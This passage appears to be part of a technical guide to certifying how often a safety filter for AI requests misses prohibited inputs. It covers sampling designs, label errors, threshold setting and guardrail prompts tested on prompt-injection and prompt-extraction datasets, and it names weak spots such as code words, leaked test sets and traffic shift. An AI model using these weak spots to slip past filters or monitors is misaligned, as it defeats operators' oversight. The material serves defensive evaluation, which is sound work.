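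The same two-sample design can cut the filter operator's labelling from about 83,000 requests to about 73,000. Suppose reviewers label only 1,500 flagged requests and find 299 prohibited ones. If the operator uses one percentage point of its 5% error probability on this sample, it can claim that the filter caught at least about 4,370 prohibited requests, which allows 44 misses. To rule out more than 44 misses with the remaining four points, reviewers must label about 71,000 passed requests and find no prohibited ones.

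In document review, reviewers often read in the order the software suggests, estimate after each batch what share of the relevant documents they have found, and stop when the estimate first reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this rule falls short on average. With a 50% target and a random sample of ten relevant documents, the review finds only about 45% of the relevant documents in a large collection. The paper's valid alternative fixes in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must reach before it stops. To claim with 95% confidence that they have found at least 99% of the relevant documents, reviewers could randomly sample 299 relevant documents and read until they have reached every one. Larger samples usually reduce the total work, because a small sample forces the review to continue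 far beyond its target.

### Labelling more where misses are likely

A filter's misses often have scores just below the threshold, so it makes sense to label more requests there. Let πᵢ be the probability that the tester samples passed request i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the request is prohibited and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of misses is

M̂ = Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sampled requests

A miss from a group sampled at a rate of one in five counts as five misses. The estimate is unbiased as long as the tester knows each case's probability of being sampled, πᵢ, and none of these probabilities is zero.

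Suppose the filter misses 20 requests a month, 18 of them among the 25,000 passed requests with the highest scores, and the operator can label 10,000 requests. If it spreads the labels evenly across all passed requests, M̂ has a standard deviation of about 44. If it uses half of them on the 25,000 highest-scoring requests, the standard deviation falls to about 21. Even sampling would need about four times as many labels to match that. Gains on real data can be smaller. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that combining score bands with weighted sampling was 2.2 to 2.5 times as efficient as random sampling for small samples of handwritten digits, and about 1.4 times as efficient for credit defaults.

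A more precise estimate must still be converted into a bound. The binomial formula doesn't apply because M̂ does not follow a binomial distribution, and in this example one low-scoring miss would count as 190. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compute an exact bound for each score band, dividing δ among the bands, and add up the bounds. If the tester finds no misses in any band, extra labels near the threshold do not tighten the total bound, because in the worst case every miss is in the band with the lowest sampling rate. Even that band therefore needs the 5.7% sampling rate of the plain elusion test.

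Score bands help when the filter has some misses and most of them are in one band. With 20 misses, a plain elusion test needs about 190,000 labels to give the filter an 80% chance of passing. If reviewers label all 25,000 high-scoring requests, they find the 18 misses there and only have to rule out more than 32 misses among the remaining requests. That requires a sample of about 82,000 more labels with no misses in it, which brings the total to about 107,000 and gives the filter an 83% chance of passing.

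### Prediction-powered inference and active labelling

A model can predict a label for every request, including the ones that no reviewer has seen. *Prediction-powered inference* combines these predictions with a small set of human labels. Let Z be the true label, g the prediction, and λ a weight on the predictions. With L labelled and U unlabelled cases, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator for the average of Z as

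θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg)

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled cases and the second over the labelled ones. The second term corrects for the model's errors, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are poor. Both sets of cases must come from the same population, and the model must not have learned from the labels that correct it. In a simulation with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time when the model was fitted to those same labels. Cross-fitting, which fits the model on one part of the data and corrects it on another, restored this to 94.0%.

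Using predictions can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the same simulation, cross-fitted intervals from 200 labels were narrower than ordinary intervals from 600. But a poor fixed predictor made the intervals slightly wider than using no predictions. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

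*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to the true positive rate, or catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate. The estimate is the catch rate among the labelled positives, plus a multiple of the catch rate the model predicts for all cases minus the rate it predicts for the labelled cases. The classifier's own score can serve as the prediction, so the method doesn't need a second model. In simulations with 1,000 labels, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

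For the filter, though, 1,000 random requests would include only about five prohibited ones, a far smaller share than in those simulations. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately in finite samples, and with five positives the approximation is not good enough for a certificate.

*Active labelling* sends reviewers the cases on which the model is least certain. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) collects each label with a known probability π and divides each correction by π, much as M̂ does. This works well if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. In an experiment with survey data, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and proposes a more cautious rule. The risk is particularly high for a safety filter, which may pass a new kind of attack with high confidence, so that active sampling rarely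 selects the attack for review.

Either method still needs at least 17,200 labels if the bound has to hold whatever the true labels are. The methods are more useful for tracking an estimate, or for systems where positives are more common.

### Errors in the reference labels

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share s₁ of the prohibited requests that the filter caught and a share s₀ of those it missed, and wrongly labels a share e of permitted requests as prohibited. With P prohibited and N permitted requests, of which the filter passes N₊, the measured miss rate is

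R′ = (s₀RP + eN₊) / (s₀RP + s₁(1−R)P + eN)

If e is zero and the reviewer is equally good at recognising caught and missed requests, the errors cancel and R′ equals R. If the reviewer tends to miss the same requests as the filter, the measured rate is too low. Suppose a filter misses 2% of 5,000 prohibited requests, and the reviewer recognises 95% of the caught ones but only 40% of the missed ones. The reviewer then counts 40 misses and 4,655 catches, for a measured miss rate of 0.85%, and the filter appears to meet the 1% limit.

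False positives have the opposite effect and can greatly inflate the measured miss rate. If the filter's true miss rate is 1% and the reviewer mislabels one permitted request in a thousand, about 975 permitted requests look like misses, and the measured miss rate is 17%. Having a second reviewer check every apparent miss largely solves this problem and takes little work because there are so few of them, but it doesn't catch prohibited requests that the first reviewer overlooked.

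Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for overlooked positives by dividing the upper bound on elusion by the lowest probability with which the reviewer recognises any positive. If that probability is 90%, the elusion test for the filter needs about 64,900 passed requests instead of 58,400. The correction fails if the reviewer never recognises some kind of positive. Suppose that, on top of the usual 5,000 prohibited requests a month, another 100 use a code word that neither the filter nor the reviewer recognises. The measured miss rate remains 50/5,000, or 1%, while the true rate is 150/5,100, or 2.9%. More labels from the same reviewer would not reveal the difference.

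Reviewers should also not know what the filter decided. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if the people who assess a sample know or can guess how the documents were coded before, there is no limit to the resulting error.

Using a language model as the reviewer makes labels cheap but adds errors of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labelled set to estimate how often the model judge recognises failures (TPR) and how often it raises false alarms (FPR). They then replace the tolerance α with

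α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) α

and lower the passing threshold further to allow for errors in the two estimates. In one of their simulations, with a 25% tolerance, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels gave a more powerful test than the human labels alone, provided the judge was accurate enough.

The approach fails at the filter's elusion limit of 0.0051%. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would flag 1.0048% of passed requests at that limit, and 1.0000% if the filter missed nothing. By the variance formula that Feng and colleagues use, estimating the FPR precisely enough to tell these two rates apart would take more than ten million human-labelled permitted requests. A model judge is more useful here for choosing which passed requests humans should label first.

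### Many requests from one user

Prohibited requests often come in clusters, because one person tries the same thing several times. If each user sends c requests, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests from the same user, then n requests carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (c−1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. For 300 requests from 30 users, with ρ = 0.5, it is about 55, so a test with no misses supports a bound of about 5% rather than 1%. One heavy user can matter even more. Suppose one person sends 1,000 of the 5,000 prohibited requests, 4,000 others send one each, and the filter treats all of a person's requests alike. The effective sample size of the whole month's traffic is then 25.

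The formula only approximates the variance, and a test with no misses gives the tester no data to estimate ρ from. Choosing the sample carefully is a better solution. If the tester draws individual requests at random from a whole month's traffic, the exact bound for that month holds however the requests cluster. Clustering matters when reviewers pull every request from a few accounts, or when the certificate is meant to cover future months with different users. In those cases, the tester can draw users at random and take one prohibited request from each. The certificate should state that the result describes the average user who sends such requests, not the average prohibited request.

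### Synthetic and red-team positives

A developer can avoid the prevalence problem by writing prohibited requests or generating them with a model, and might collect 299 of them in an afternoon. But the resulting miss-rate bound applies to a different population from the prohibited requests the system receives in use.

| Source of positives | What a test with no misses can certify | What remains open |
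| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of real traffic | Prohibited requests from the period sampled | Later changes in traffic |
| Variants from a fixed generator | Variants that this generator produces | Attacks it cannot produce, and how often real users send such variants |
| Random sample of all red-team attempts | Attempts by similar testers with the same instructions and effort | Other attackers, and how common these attacks are |
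| Red-team attacks selected because they worked | Only that the filter blocks these particular attacks | The miss rate in any wider population |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to certify against a declared generator, such as a model that paraphrases real positives. The tester can bound either the probability that at least one variant of a request gets through or the average share of variants that do. To bound the average share, the tester draws one variant at random for each original request, which keeps the outcomes independent and the binomial bound exact. With 300 originals, no misses and an error probability of 2.5%, the upper bound on the average share is 1.2%.

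A good result on synthetic data is weak evidence about real traffic unless the operator knows how much of that traffic the generator represents. Suppose the generator accurately represents 80% of real prohibited requests, and the filter's certified miss rate on them is 1%. If nothing is known about the other 20%, the filter could miss all of them, so the bound on its miss rate for real prohibited requests is 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%. Synthetic prohibited requests are still useful for testing attacks that are too rare to sample, as long as the certificate identifies the generator.

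### Test cases that leak into training

Another weakness of public test sets is that developers may train on them by accident. Suppose a filter misses 2% of new prohibited requests but has memorised 239 of the 299 in its test. It only has to catch the other 60, so its chance of passing rises from 0.2% to 30%.

The Polish safety classifier described in *Baszta* (2026) shows how easily test cases can end up in the training data. Before evaluating the classifier, its developers compared six public benchmarks with the training data, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. They found that the training data contained the test sets of PL-Guard, which would otherwise have been an ideal external benchmark. They kept only four of the six benchmarks and removed the matching cases from those that partly overlapped with the training data.

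Removing leaked cases can noticeably change the result. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard model caught 80.6% of attacks in one benchmark, including 99.6% in a category that had leaked into training. Without that category, it caught 78.4%, so its miss rate rose from 19.4% to 21.6%. Part of the rise may reflect the loss of one type of attack. On a Russian test set that the model had partly seen, it caught 99.9%, and removing the known overlaps barely changed this because the model had missed only four cases in the whole set. The paper still does not treat the figure as independent evidence.

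Text matching also misses paraphrases. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared sequences of ten or more words between its training data and two benchmarks. That makes verbatim copying unlikely but doesn't rule out reworded test cases. New test cases provide stronger evidence. In a comparison of ten guard models, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on novel prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause, although the new prompts may also have been harder. For a certificate, the safest test cases are requests that arrived after the developer froze the training data, which again requires finding 299 prohibited requests among 59,800.

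## Setting a threshold or choosing a version under a miss-rate limit

A test on 299 fresh positives with no misses certifies a filter that the operator had completely fixed before the test. Because positives are so expensive to collect, operators usually also want to use the same sample to set the threshold or choose which of several versions to release. This changes the calculation, because the binomial formula applies to a single fixed filter and does not account for using the sample to choose it.

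### How a search invalidates the bound

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the filter. Each misses just over 1% of prohibited requests, and their misses are unrelated. Any one version has about a 5% chance of catching all 299 requests in the test, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. If the developer releases that version and computes its bound as if it were the only one tested, the certificate will give a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The developer therefore has a 64% chance of wrongly certifying a filter, when 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

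Setting a threshold creates a similar problem. Suppose the operator has the filter's scores for 1,000 positives and raises the threshold until the filter misses exactly ten of them, an observed miss rate of 1%. The count of ten carries no information, because the operator would have reached it with any filter. Only the threshold varies from sample to sample, and in 58% of samples it is high enough that the true miss rate exceeds 1%.

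Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set each threshold so that the observed rate of the more serious error was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

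### Choosing the threshold by rank

*Neyman–Pearson classification* means minimising one kind of error while keeping a more serious kind below a fixed limit. For the filter, the more serious error is a miss and the other is a false alarm. Tong and colleagues propose an "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any model that gives each case a score.

The developer trains the scoring model, keeping n positives out of training. The model then scores these positives, and the operator picks a rank k and sets the threshold at the kth-lowest score. The filter flags every request that scores at or above the threshold, so it misses at most k−1 of the n positives.

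To find the right k, let q be the score below which exactly a share α of all prohibited requests fall. The threshold is too high only if the kth-lowest score is above q, which happens when fewer than k of the sampled positives score below q. The number that do is binomial, so the probability of a violation is

v(k) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1−α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k−1

The operator chooses the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ. With 1,000 positives, α = 1% and δ = 5%, v(5) is 2.9% and v(6) is 6.6%, so the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The filter then misses four of the 1,000 positives, an observed rate of 0.4%. With fewer than 299 positives, even the lowest score can't serve as the threshold, because v(1), which equals (1−α)ⁿ, exceeds δ.

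This is the same sum that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for k−1 misses. It remains valid when the operator chooses a threshold because n, α and δ determine the rank before the operator sees any scores. The calculation doesn't extend to a search over prompts or models, which have no such ranking.

The formula is exact when no two scores are equal and overstates the risk when there are ties. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data. A badly trained model still gets a valid threshold, but it raises more false alarms. The positives used for ranking must not be used for training. By default, the algorithm trains on half of the available positives and ranks the other half, so the example would need 2,000 positives in all.

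### Average and high-probability guarantees

The rank rule gives a *high-probability guarantee*: except with probability δ, the filter the operator deploys has a miss rate of at most α. *Conformal risk control* gives an *average guarantee*, which limits the miss rate averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn.

The average guarantee follows from exchangeability. If a new prohibited request is exchangeable with the n calibration positives, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls below the kth-lowest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1), or less if there are ties. To keep this at or below α, the operator chooses the largest k that satisfies

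k / (n+1) ≤ α

With 1,000 positives and α = 1%, k is 10 and the filter misses nine positives, more than twice as many as the high-probability rule allows.

The two guarantees differ because the true miss rate depends on which positives the operator happened to draw. When the threshold is the kth-lowest score among the n positives, the true miss rate follows a Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution, the same one that describes the kth-lowest of the n random numbers behind the Clopper–Pearson bound. The table applies this distribution to the three thresholds.

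| Threshold, with 1,000 positives | Misses in the sample | Average true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 1% | Level exceeded in 5% of samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11th-lowest score (observed rate of 1%) | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 1.69% |
| 10th-lowest score (average guarantee) | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 1.57% |
| 5th-lowest score (high-probability guarantee) | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% | 0.91% |

An operator who relies on the average guarantee has a 46% chance of deploying a filter that violates the limit. That may be acceptable if the operator draws a new sample and resets the threshold every month, because months above 1% and months below it average out. For a single filter that will run unchanged for a year, the certificate should give the high-probability guarantee. At α = 1%, the average guarantee needs only 99 positives, compared with 299 for the high-probability guarantee. With exactly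 99, the chance of exceeding 1% is 37%, and a few filters have much higher miss rates.

*Risk-controlling prediction sets*, a forerunner of Learn then Test, provide the high-probability guarantee for losses that vary in degree, rather than only for hits and misses. The name comes from systems that output a set, such as all the pixels of a scan that may show a tumour, where a larger set leaves out less of the tumour. An operator could use the same method to limit the average severity of the requests that a filter lets through. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the method requires a single setting, such as a threshold, and a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting increases.

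The operator starts with the threshold that flags everything and raises it in steps, computing an upper bound on the loss at each one. The operator keeps the last threshold before the bound first exceeds α. The bound needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried, because the true loss never falls as the threshold rises. The loss therefore crosses α at only one point, and the procedure fails only if the bound at that point is too low. For ordinary misses and the exact binomial bound, this gives the same threshold as the rank rule.

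### Certifying one of several candidates

Versions of a filter usually differ in more than a threshold. One may use another prompt, another model or an extra rule, and nobody can say in advance which version misses less. *Learn then Test* is designed for such cases. For each candidate j, it sets up the null hypothesis that the candidate violates the limit:

Hⱼ: Rⱼ > α

Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the candidate. The test uses a *p-value*, which here is the binomial probability of finding as many misses as the candidate had, or fewer, if its true miss rate were exactly α.

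A single candidate can be certified if its p-value is at most δ. For N candidates, the *Bonferroni correction* lowers this cutoff to δ/N, dividing the error probability as for subgroups. The correction is valid even when all candidates are tested on the same requests. The operator may pick any certified candidate, including the one with the fewest false alarms on the same test data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

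Splitting δ = 5% equally among 20 candidates gives each test an error probability of 0.25%. Certifying a candidate with no misses then takes 597 positives instead of 299. With a fixed sample of 1,000 positives, a candidate can have at most one miss and still be certified, compared with four if it were the only candidate. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.2% would pass the corrected test 41% of the time, down from 95% for a single test. The correction is still needed if each candidate has its own sample, because any of the 20 could pass by luck.

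The operator can avoid the correction by testing the candidates in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data. In *fixed-sequence testing*, each candidate is tested at the full δ of 5%, and testing stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most 5%. If the order is poorly chosen and the first candidate fails, the operator certifies nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with the error probability divided among them, and describe how to learn an order from a separate part of the data.

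An operator who favours one candidate can also give it a larger share of δ. If that candidate gets four of the five percentage points, it needs 321 positives without a miss. The other 19 split the remaining point equally and need 752 each. A more elaborate scheme in *Learn then Test* reassigns a candidate's share, once it is certified, to those not yet certified.

For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the p-value by combining two general inequalities. For four misses in 1,000 at α = 1%, this general p-value is 7.8%, which is too high to grant the certificate, whereas the exact binomial p-value is 2.9%.

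*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same approach to text written by a language model. It checks the text claim by claim with a guardrail model and goes back to rewrite claims that the model flags as unsafe. Its settings include how readily it goes back, and the procedure certifies a group of settings by dividing the error probability among them. A serious limitation is that the guardrail model also scores the risk. The certificate therefore bounds only the model's risk score, so it misses any kind of harmful text that the model fails to detect.

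### Using the same test set again

Learn then Test assumes that the operator lists all the candidates before testing begins. In practice, developers test a version, see that it fails, change it and try again. Suppose a filter misses six of 299 test requests and the developer adds those six to a block list. The next version passes the same test without a miss, although its miss rate on new requests has hardly changed.

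Hiding the individual requests helps, but even a pass or a fail gives the developer information about the test set. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models*, which describes an automatic testing system for software teams, accounts for this by counting the versions a developer might submit. The developer may respond to each possible history of results with a different version, so over H pass-or-fail tests there are fewer than 2ᴴ possible versions. If each test has an error probability of δ/2ᴴ, the bound holds for all these versions with probability at least 1 − δ.

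The sample size depends only on the logarithm of the exponential, so it isn't prohibitive. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence takes about 46,000 labels. Testing 32 models takes about 63,000 if the developer sees none of the results and almost 157,000 if the developer sees each one. The table applies the same reasoning to the filter and the exact test without misses.

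| How the operator tests up to 20 versions | Positives needed at α = 1%, δ = 5% |
| --- | --- |
| All versions fixed in advance, or results withheld | 597 |
| Pass or fail reported, new test set after the first pass | 597 |
| Pass or fail reported, same test set throughout | 1,678 |
| New test set for every version | 11,940 |

Retiring the test set as soon as a version passes requires no extra positives, because every result a developer sees while the set is in use is a failure. This rule suits an operator who needs one certified version. Developers can then use the old test set for their own work, but the operator must collect another 597 positives before certifying again.

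A *reusable holdout* gives the developer more than a pass or a fail while limiting what the test data reveal. Jawad and colleagues use a version called Guess-and-Check. For each new prompt, the procedure computes an upper bound from the training data as a guess. If the guess is above α, the prompt fails and the procedure doesn't use the holdout. Otherwise, it computes the corresponding bound on the holdout. If the guess is higher than the holdout bound, the developer receives only the guess and learns that the check succeeded. If not, the developer receives a rounded version of the holdout estimate plus a margin, and the procedure records a failed check.

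Each check uses up some of the error probability, a failed check uses up more, and the search ends when too little remains. With Jawad and colleagues' weights, the 20th check, after 19 successes, has an error probability of about 0.005%. To pass that check, a prompt for the filter would need about 1,000 holdout positives without a miss. The training data must include about as many positives, because the guess also has to be below 1%.

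### Guardrails chosen by their system prompt

Many commercial language models return only a decision to block or allow, with no score on which an operator could set a threshold. Jawad and colleagues therefore control the miss rate through the system prompt, the model's written instructions. They compare two procedures, both with δ = 10%.

*CPS* certifies prompts from a fixed pool of 20. To build the pool, it draws 20 random samples from the training data and uses an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA to write one prompt from each. It then tests all 20 prompts on separate certification data with the Bonferroni correction, and selects the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs.

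*CRISP* searches adaptively, using a language model to rewrite up to two prompts in each of 20 rounds. The model loosens the best certified prompt using examples of harmless inputs that the prompt blocked, and tightens the most promising uncertified prompt using examples of attacks that it missed. All the examples come from the training data. The certification attacks influence the search only through Guess-and-Check, and the harmless certification inputs stay unused until the final selection.

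Jawad and colleagues ran both procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains outside texts, some with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains users' direct attempts to override a model's instructions. SPL tests whether a model's reply reveals a confidential system prompt, and SID tests whether it discloses private information. The researchers used about 20% of each dataset for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.

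| Dataset | Attacks for certification | Harmless inputs for certification | Attacks in the final test | Harmless inputs in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA | 903 | 897 | 294 | 303 |
| Deepset | 149 | 248 | 55 | 77 |
| SPL | 140 | 138 | 52 | 40 |
| SID | 889 | 909 | 306 | 291 |

The tests on BIPIA and Deepset used two models as filters and three tolerances. The next table gives the share of attacks missed in the final test, and then the share of harmless inputs that passed. In each row, α is the certified limit on the miss rate.

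| Dataset and filter model | α | CPS: missed / passed | CRISP: missed / passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% |
| | 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | none certified | 2% / 83% |
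| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |
| SPL, gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 21% / 78% | 8% / 60% |
| SID, gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 15% / 97% | 22% / 96% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its miss-rate limit in the final test. The ordinary optimisers maximise average accuracy and don't limit the miss rate. On BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini, GEPA's prompt let through 95% of harmless inputs but missed 40% of attacks. CPS takes all its candidate prompts from GEPA, which probably explains why it certified none in that setting at a limit of 10% or 20%.

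When there are fewer certification attacks, a prompt also needs a lower observed miss rate to pass. With 20 candidates and α = 10%, a prompt for BIPIA can miss up to 67 of the 903 certification attacks (7.4%), while a prompt for Deepset can miss only five of 149 (3.4%).

CRISP made most of its improvements early. In a separate run on BIPIA with α = 20%, the starting prompt failed certification, but a single rewrite produced a certified prompt that let through 50% of harmless test inputs. That share rose to 83% after ten rounds and stayed there through round 40.

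One final test per setting is limited evidence for a claim about probabilities, so Jawad and colleagues also re-split the BIPIA data 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini on each split. At α = 20%, it certified a prompt in 49 runs, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit in the final test. At α = 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The runs share one pool of data, so they are not 50 independent experiments. The average miss rate was 9% at α = 20% and 15% at α = 30%, about half the limit in each case. A less cautious procedure might have allowed more misses in order to block fewer harmless inputs.

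The guarantee for harmless inputs is much weaker than the one for attacks. For CPS on BIPIA, it ensures only that the chosen prompt's pass rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's, with an additional 5% error probability.

### Limiting false alarms instead

An operator can use the same calibration to limit false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for phishing and spam detectors so that, on average, at most 1% of legitimate emails trigger an alarm. The table compares these thresholds with ordinary ones tuned on validation data.

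| Model | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, calibrated threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, calibrated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrated threshold cut false alarms by four-fifths but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. At the higher rate, the request filter would let through 625 prohibited requests a month instead of 310. Bista and colleagues do not guarantee any level of recall, and they advise rejecting a model if the false-alarm limit makes its recall too low. They would reject GPT-4o's single-run scores for this reason.

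The losses are so large partly because the language models' scores were very coarse. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10, while BERT used 1,176. A threshold can only go between two values, so a small change in the target may have no effect or may reclassify a large block of emails at once. With GPT-4o at a non-zero temperature, which makes its answers vary, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%.

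The false-alarm limit is also guaranteed only on average across calibration sets. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on random sets of 100 legitimate emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so the rate for an individual threshold could exceed 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

### When only flagging everything is valid

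A threshold rule can always return a valid threshold, because flagging everything is valid. With too few positives, it can return no other threshold, even for the best filter. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested 23 models as judges of instructions for AI agents, using 35 violating instructions and 97 permitted ones. It repeatedly split the data in half, calibrated on one half by conformal risk control, and tested on the other. At α = 5%, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges.

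The sample size is enough to explain this. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and the average guarantee at α = 5% needs at least 19, because 1/(n+1) must not exceed α. At α = 10%, the Gemma-2-9B judge missed about 1% of violations but still blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

More data helps only up to a point if some positives look like permitted cases. Suppose the filter catches 98% of prohibited requests easily, but the other 2% get scores with exactly the same distribution as those of permitted requests. Even with perfect knowledge of the scores, keeping the miss rate at 1% requires flagging half of these lookalikes, and therefore half of all permitted requests, or 497,500 a month. With 1,000 positives, the high-probability rule gives an average miss rate of 0.5%, so the filter flags three-quarters of permitted requests. With 299 positives, it flags five-sixths.

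Developers cannot avoid this trade-off by using the same scores more cleverly. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible test, to show that each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-alarm rate for a given set of information. To do better, the developer has to give the filter more information, for example by letting it see the whole conversation or by using a better model.

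Coarse scores can have the same effect. If more than 1% of prohibited requests get the lowest possible score, only a threshold that flags everything meets a 1% limit. In the experiments by Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 still missed 3% of phishing and spam emails with up to 10% false alarms allowed. The next lower threshold would have flagged roughly a tenth or more of the legitimate calibration emails.

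When a procedure that chooses from a list of prompts cannot certify any of them, it returns no certificate instead of flagging everything. The practical result is the same. If the CPS pool included a prompt that blocks every input, almost all of these cases would produce a valid but useless certificate. A certificate should therefore always state the false-alarm rate next to the miss rate.

### How abstention changes the certified quantity

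A filter can refer uncertain requests to a human reviewer instead of flagging or passing them. This *abstention* can relieve the pressure to flag everything, but it leaves open what counts as a miss. Suppose that of 5,000 prohibited requests a month, the filter flags 3,950, passes 50 and refers 1,000, and that reviewers wrongly approve 10% of those 1,000.

| Quantity certified | Calculation | Miss rate |
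| --- | --- | --- |
| Positives the filter itself passes, among all positives | 50 ÷ 5,000 | 1% |
| Positives the filter itself passes, among those it decides | 50 ÷ 4,000 | 1.25% |
| Positives that get through in the end | (50 + 100) ÷ 5,000 | 3% |

The figure that matters for safety is 3%, and certifying it requires testing the filter and its reviewers together. An operator who certifies only the filter assumes the reviewers are perfect. Similarly, for agents, *What Can Be Enforced?* treats human review as equivalent to an automatic safeguard only if the reviewer never approves an action that breaks the policy.

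The miss rate among decided cases can also rise when the filter refers more cases. If the filter refers another 1,000 prohibited requests that it would have caught, this rate rises from 1.25% to 1.67%, although the filter itself lets no more through. Methods that rely on a steadily rising loss, such as risk-controlling prediction sets, don't apply to this rate. Learn then Test does apply, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use it for *selective classification*, in which a model answers only some of the cases.

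Referrals also increase the sample needed. To certify a 1% miss rate among decided cases, the operator needs 299 positives that the filter decided, with none missed. If the filter refers a fifth of positives, the operator needs about 374 positives on average to get 299 decided ones. The certificate must also include the referral rate, because a filter could meet almost any limit on decided cases by referring nearly everything. If the filter refers 2% of all requests, reviewers receive 20,000 a month, which is about 167 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

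## What happens to the bound when the cases change

A certificate describes the prohibited requests the filter was receiving when the tester drew the sample, but the operator cares about the requests that arrive afterwards. The number or mix of prohibited requests may change, or the operator may redefine what counts as prohibited.

### More positives, different positives and new definitions

If prohibited requests double in number but are otherwise like the earlier ones, twice as many get through. The miss rate stays the same, so the certificate still holds. Researchers call it *label shift* when the labels change in frequency but the cases with each label look the same as before. A bound on elusion may no longer hold after such a change, because the share of prohibited requests among the passed ones roughly doubles.

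But whatever causes a surge in positives often changes their mix too. Suppose the extra 5,000 requests come from a forum whose members share a trick, and the filter misses 3% of them. It then misses 200 of the 10,000 requests, or 2%.

The mix of prohibited requests can also change while their total stays the same. Suppose the filter misses 0.5% of prohibited requests in English and 5.5% of those in other languages. If a tenth of prohibited requests are in other languages, the overall miss rate is 1%. If that share rises to 40%, the miss rate is 2.5%, although the filter treats every request as it did before. This is *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input keeps its label. People who adapt to a filter also change this mix, because they drop the wordings it blocks and keep the ones that get through.

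A new definition changes which requests count as positives. Suppose the filter misses 50 of the 5,000 requests a month that version 4 of the content policy prohibits, or 1%. If version 5 prohibits another 200 requests a month and the filter passes all of them, it misses 250 of 5,200, or 4.8%. A narrower policy can also raise the miss rate. If version 5 instead permits 2,000 requests that the filter always caught, the same 50 misses are 1.7% of the remaining 3,000.

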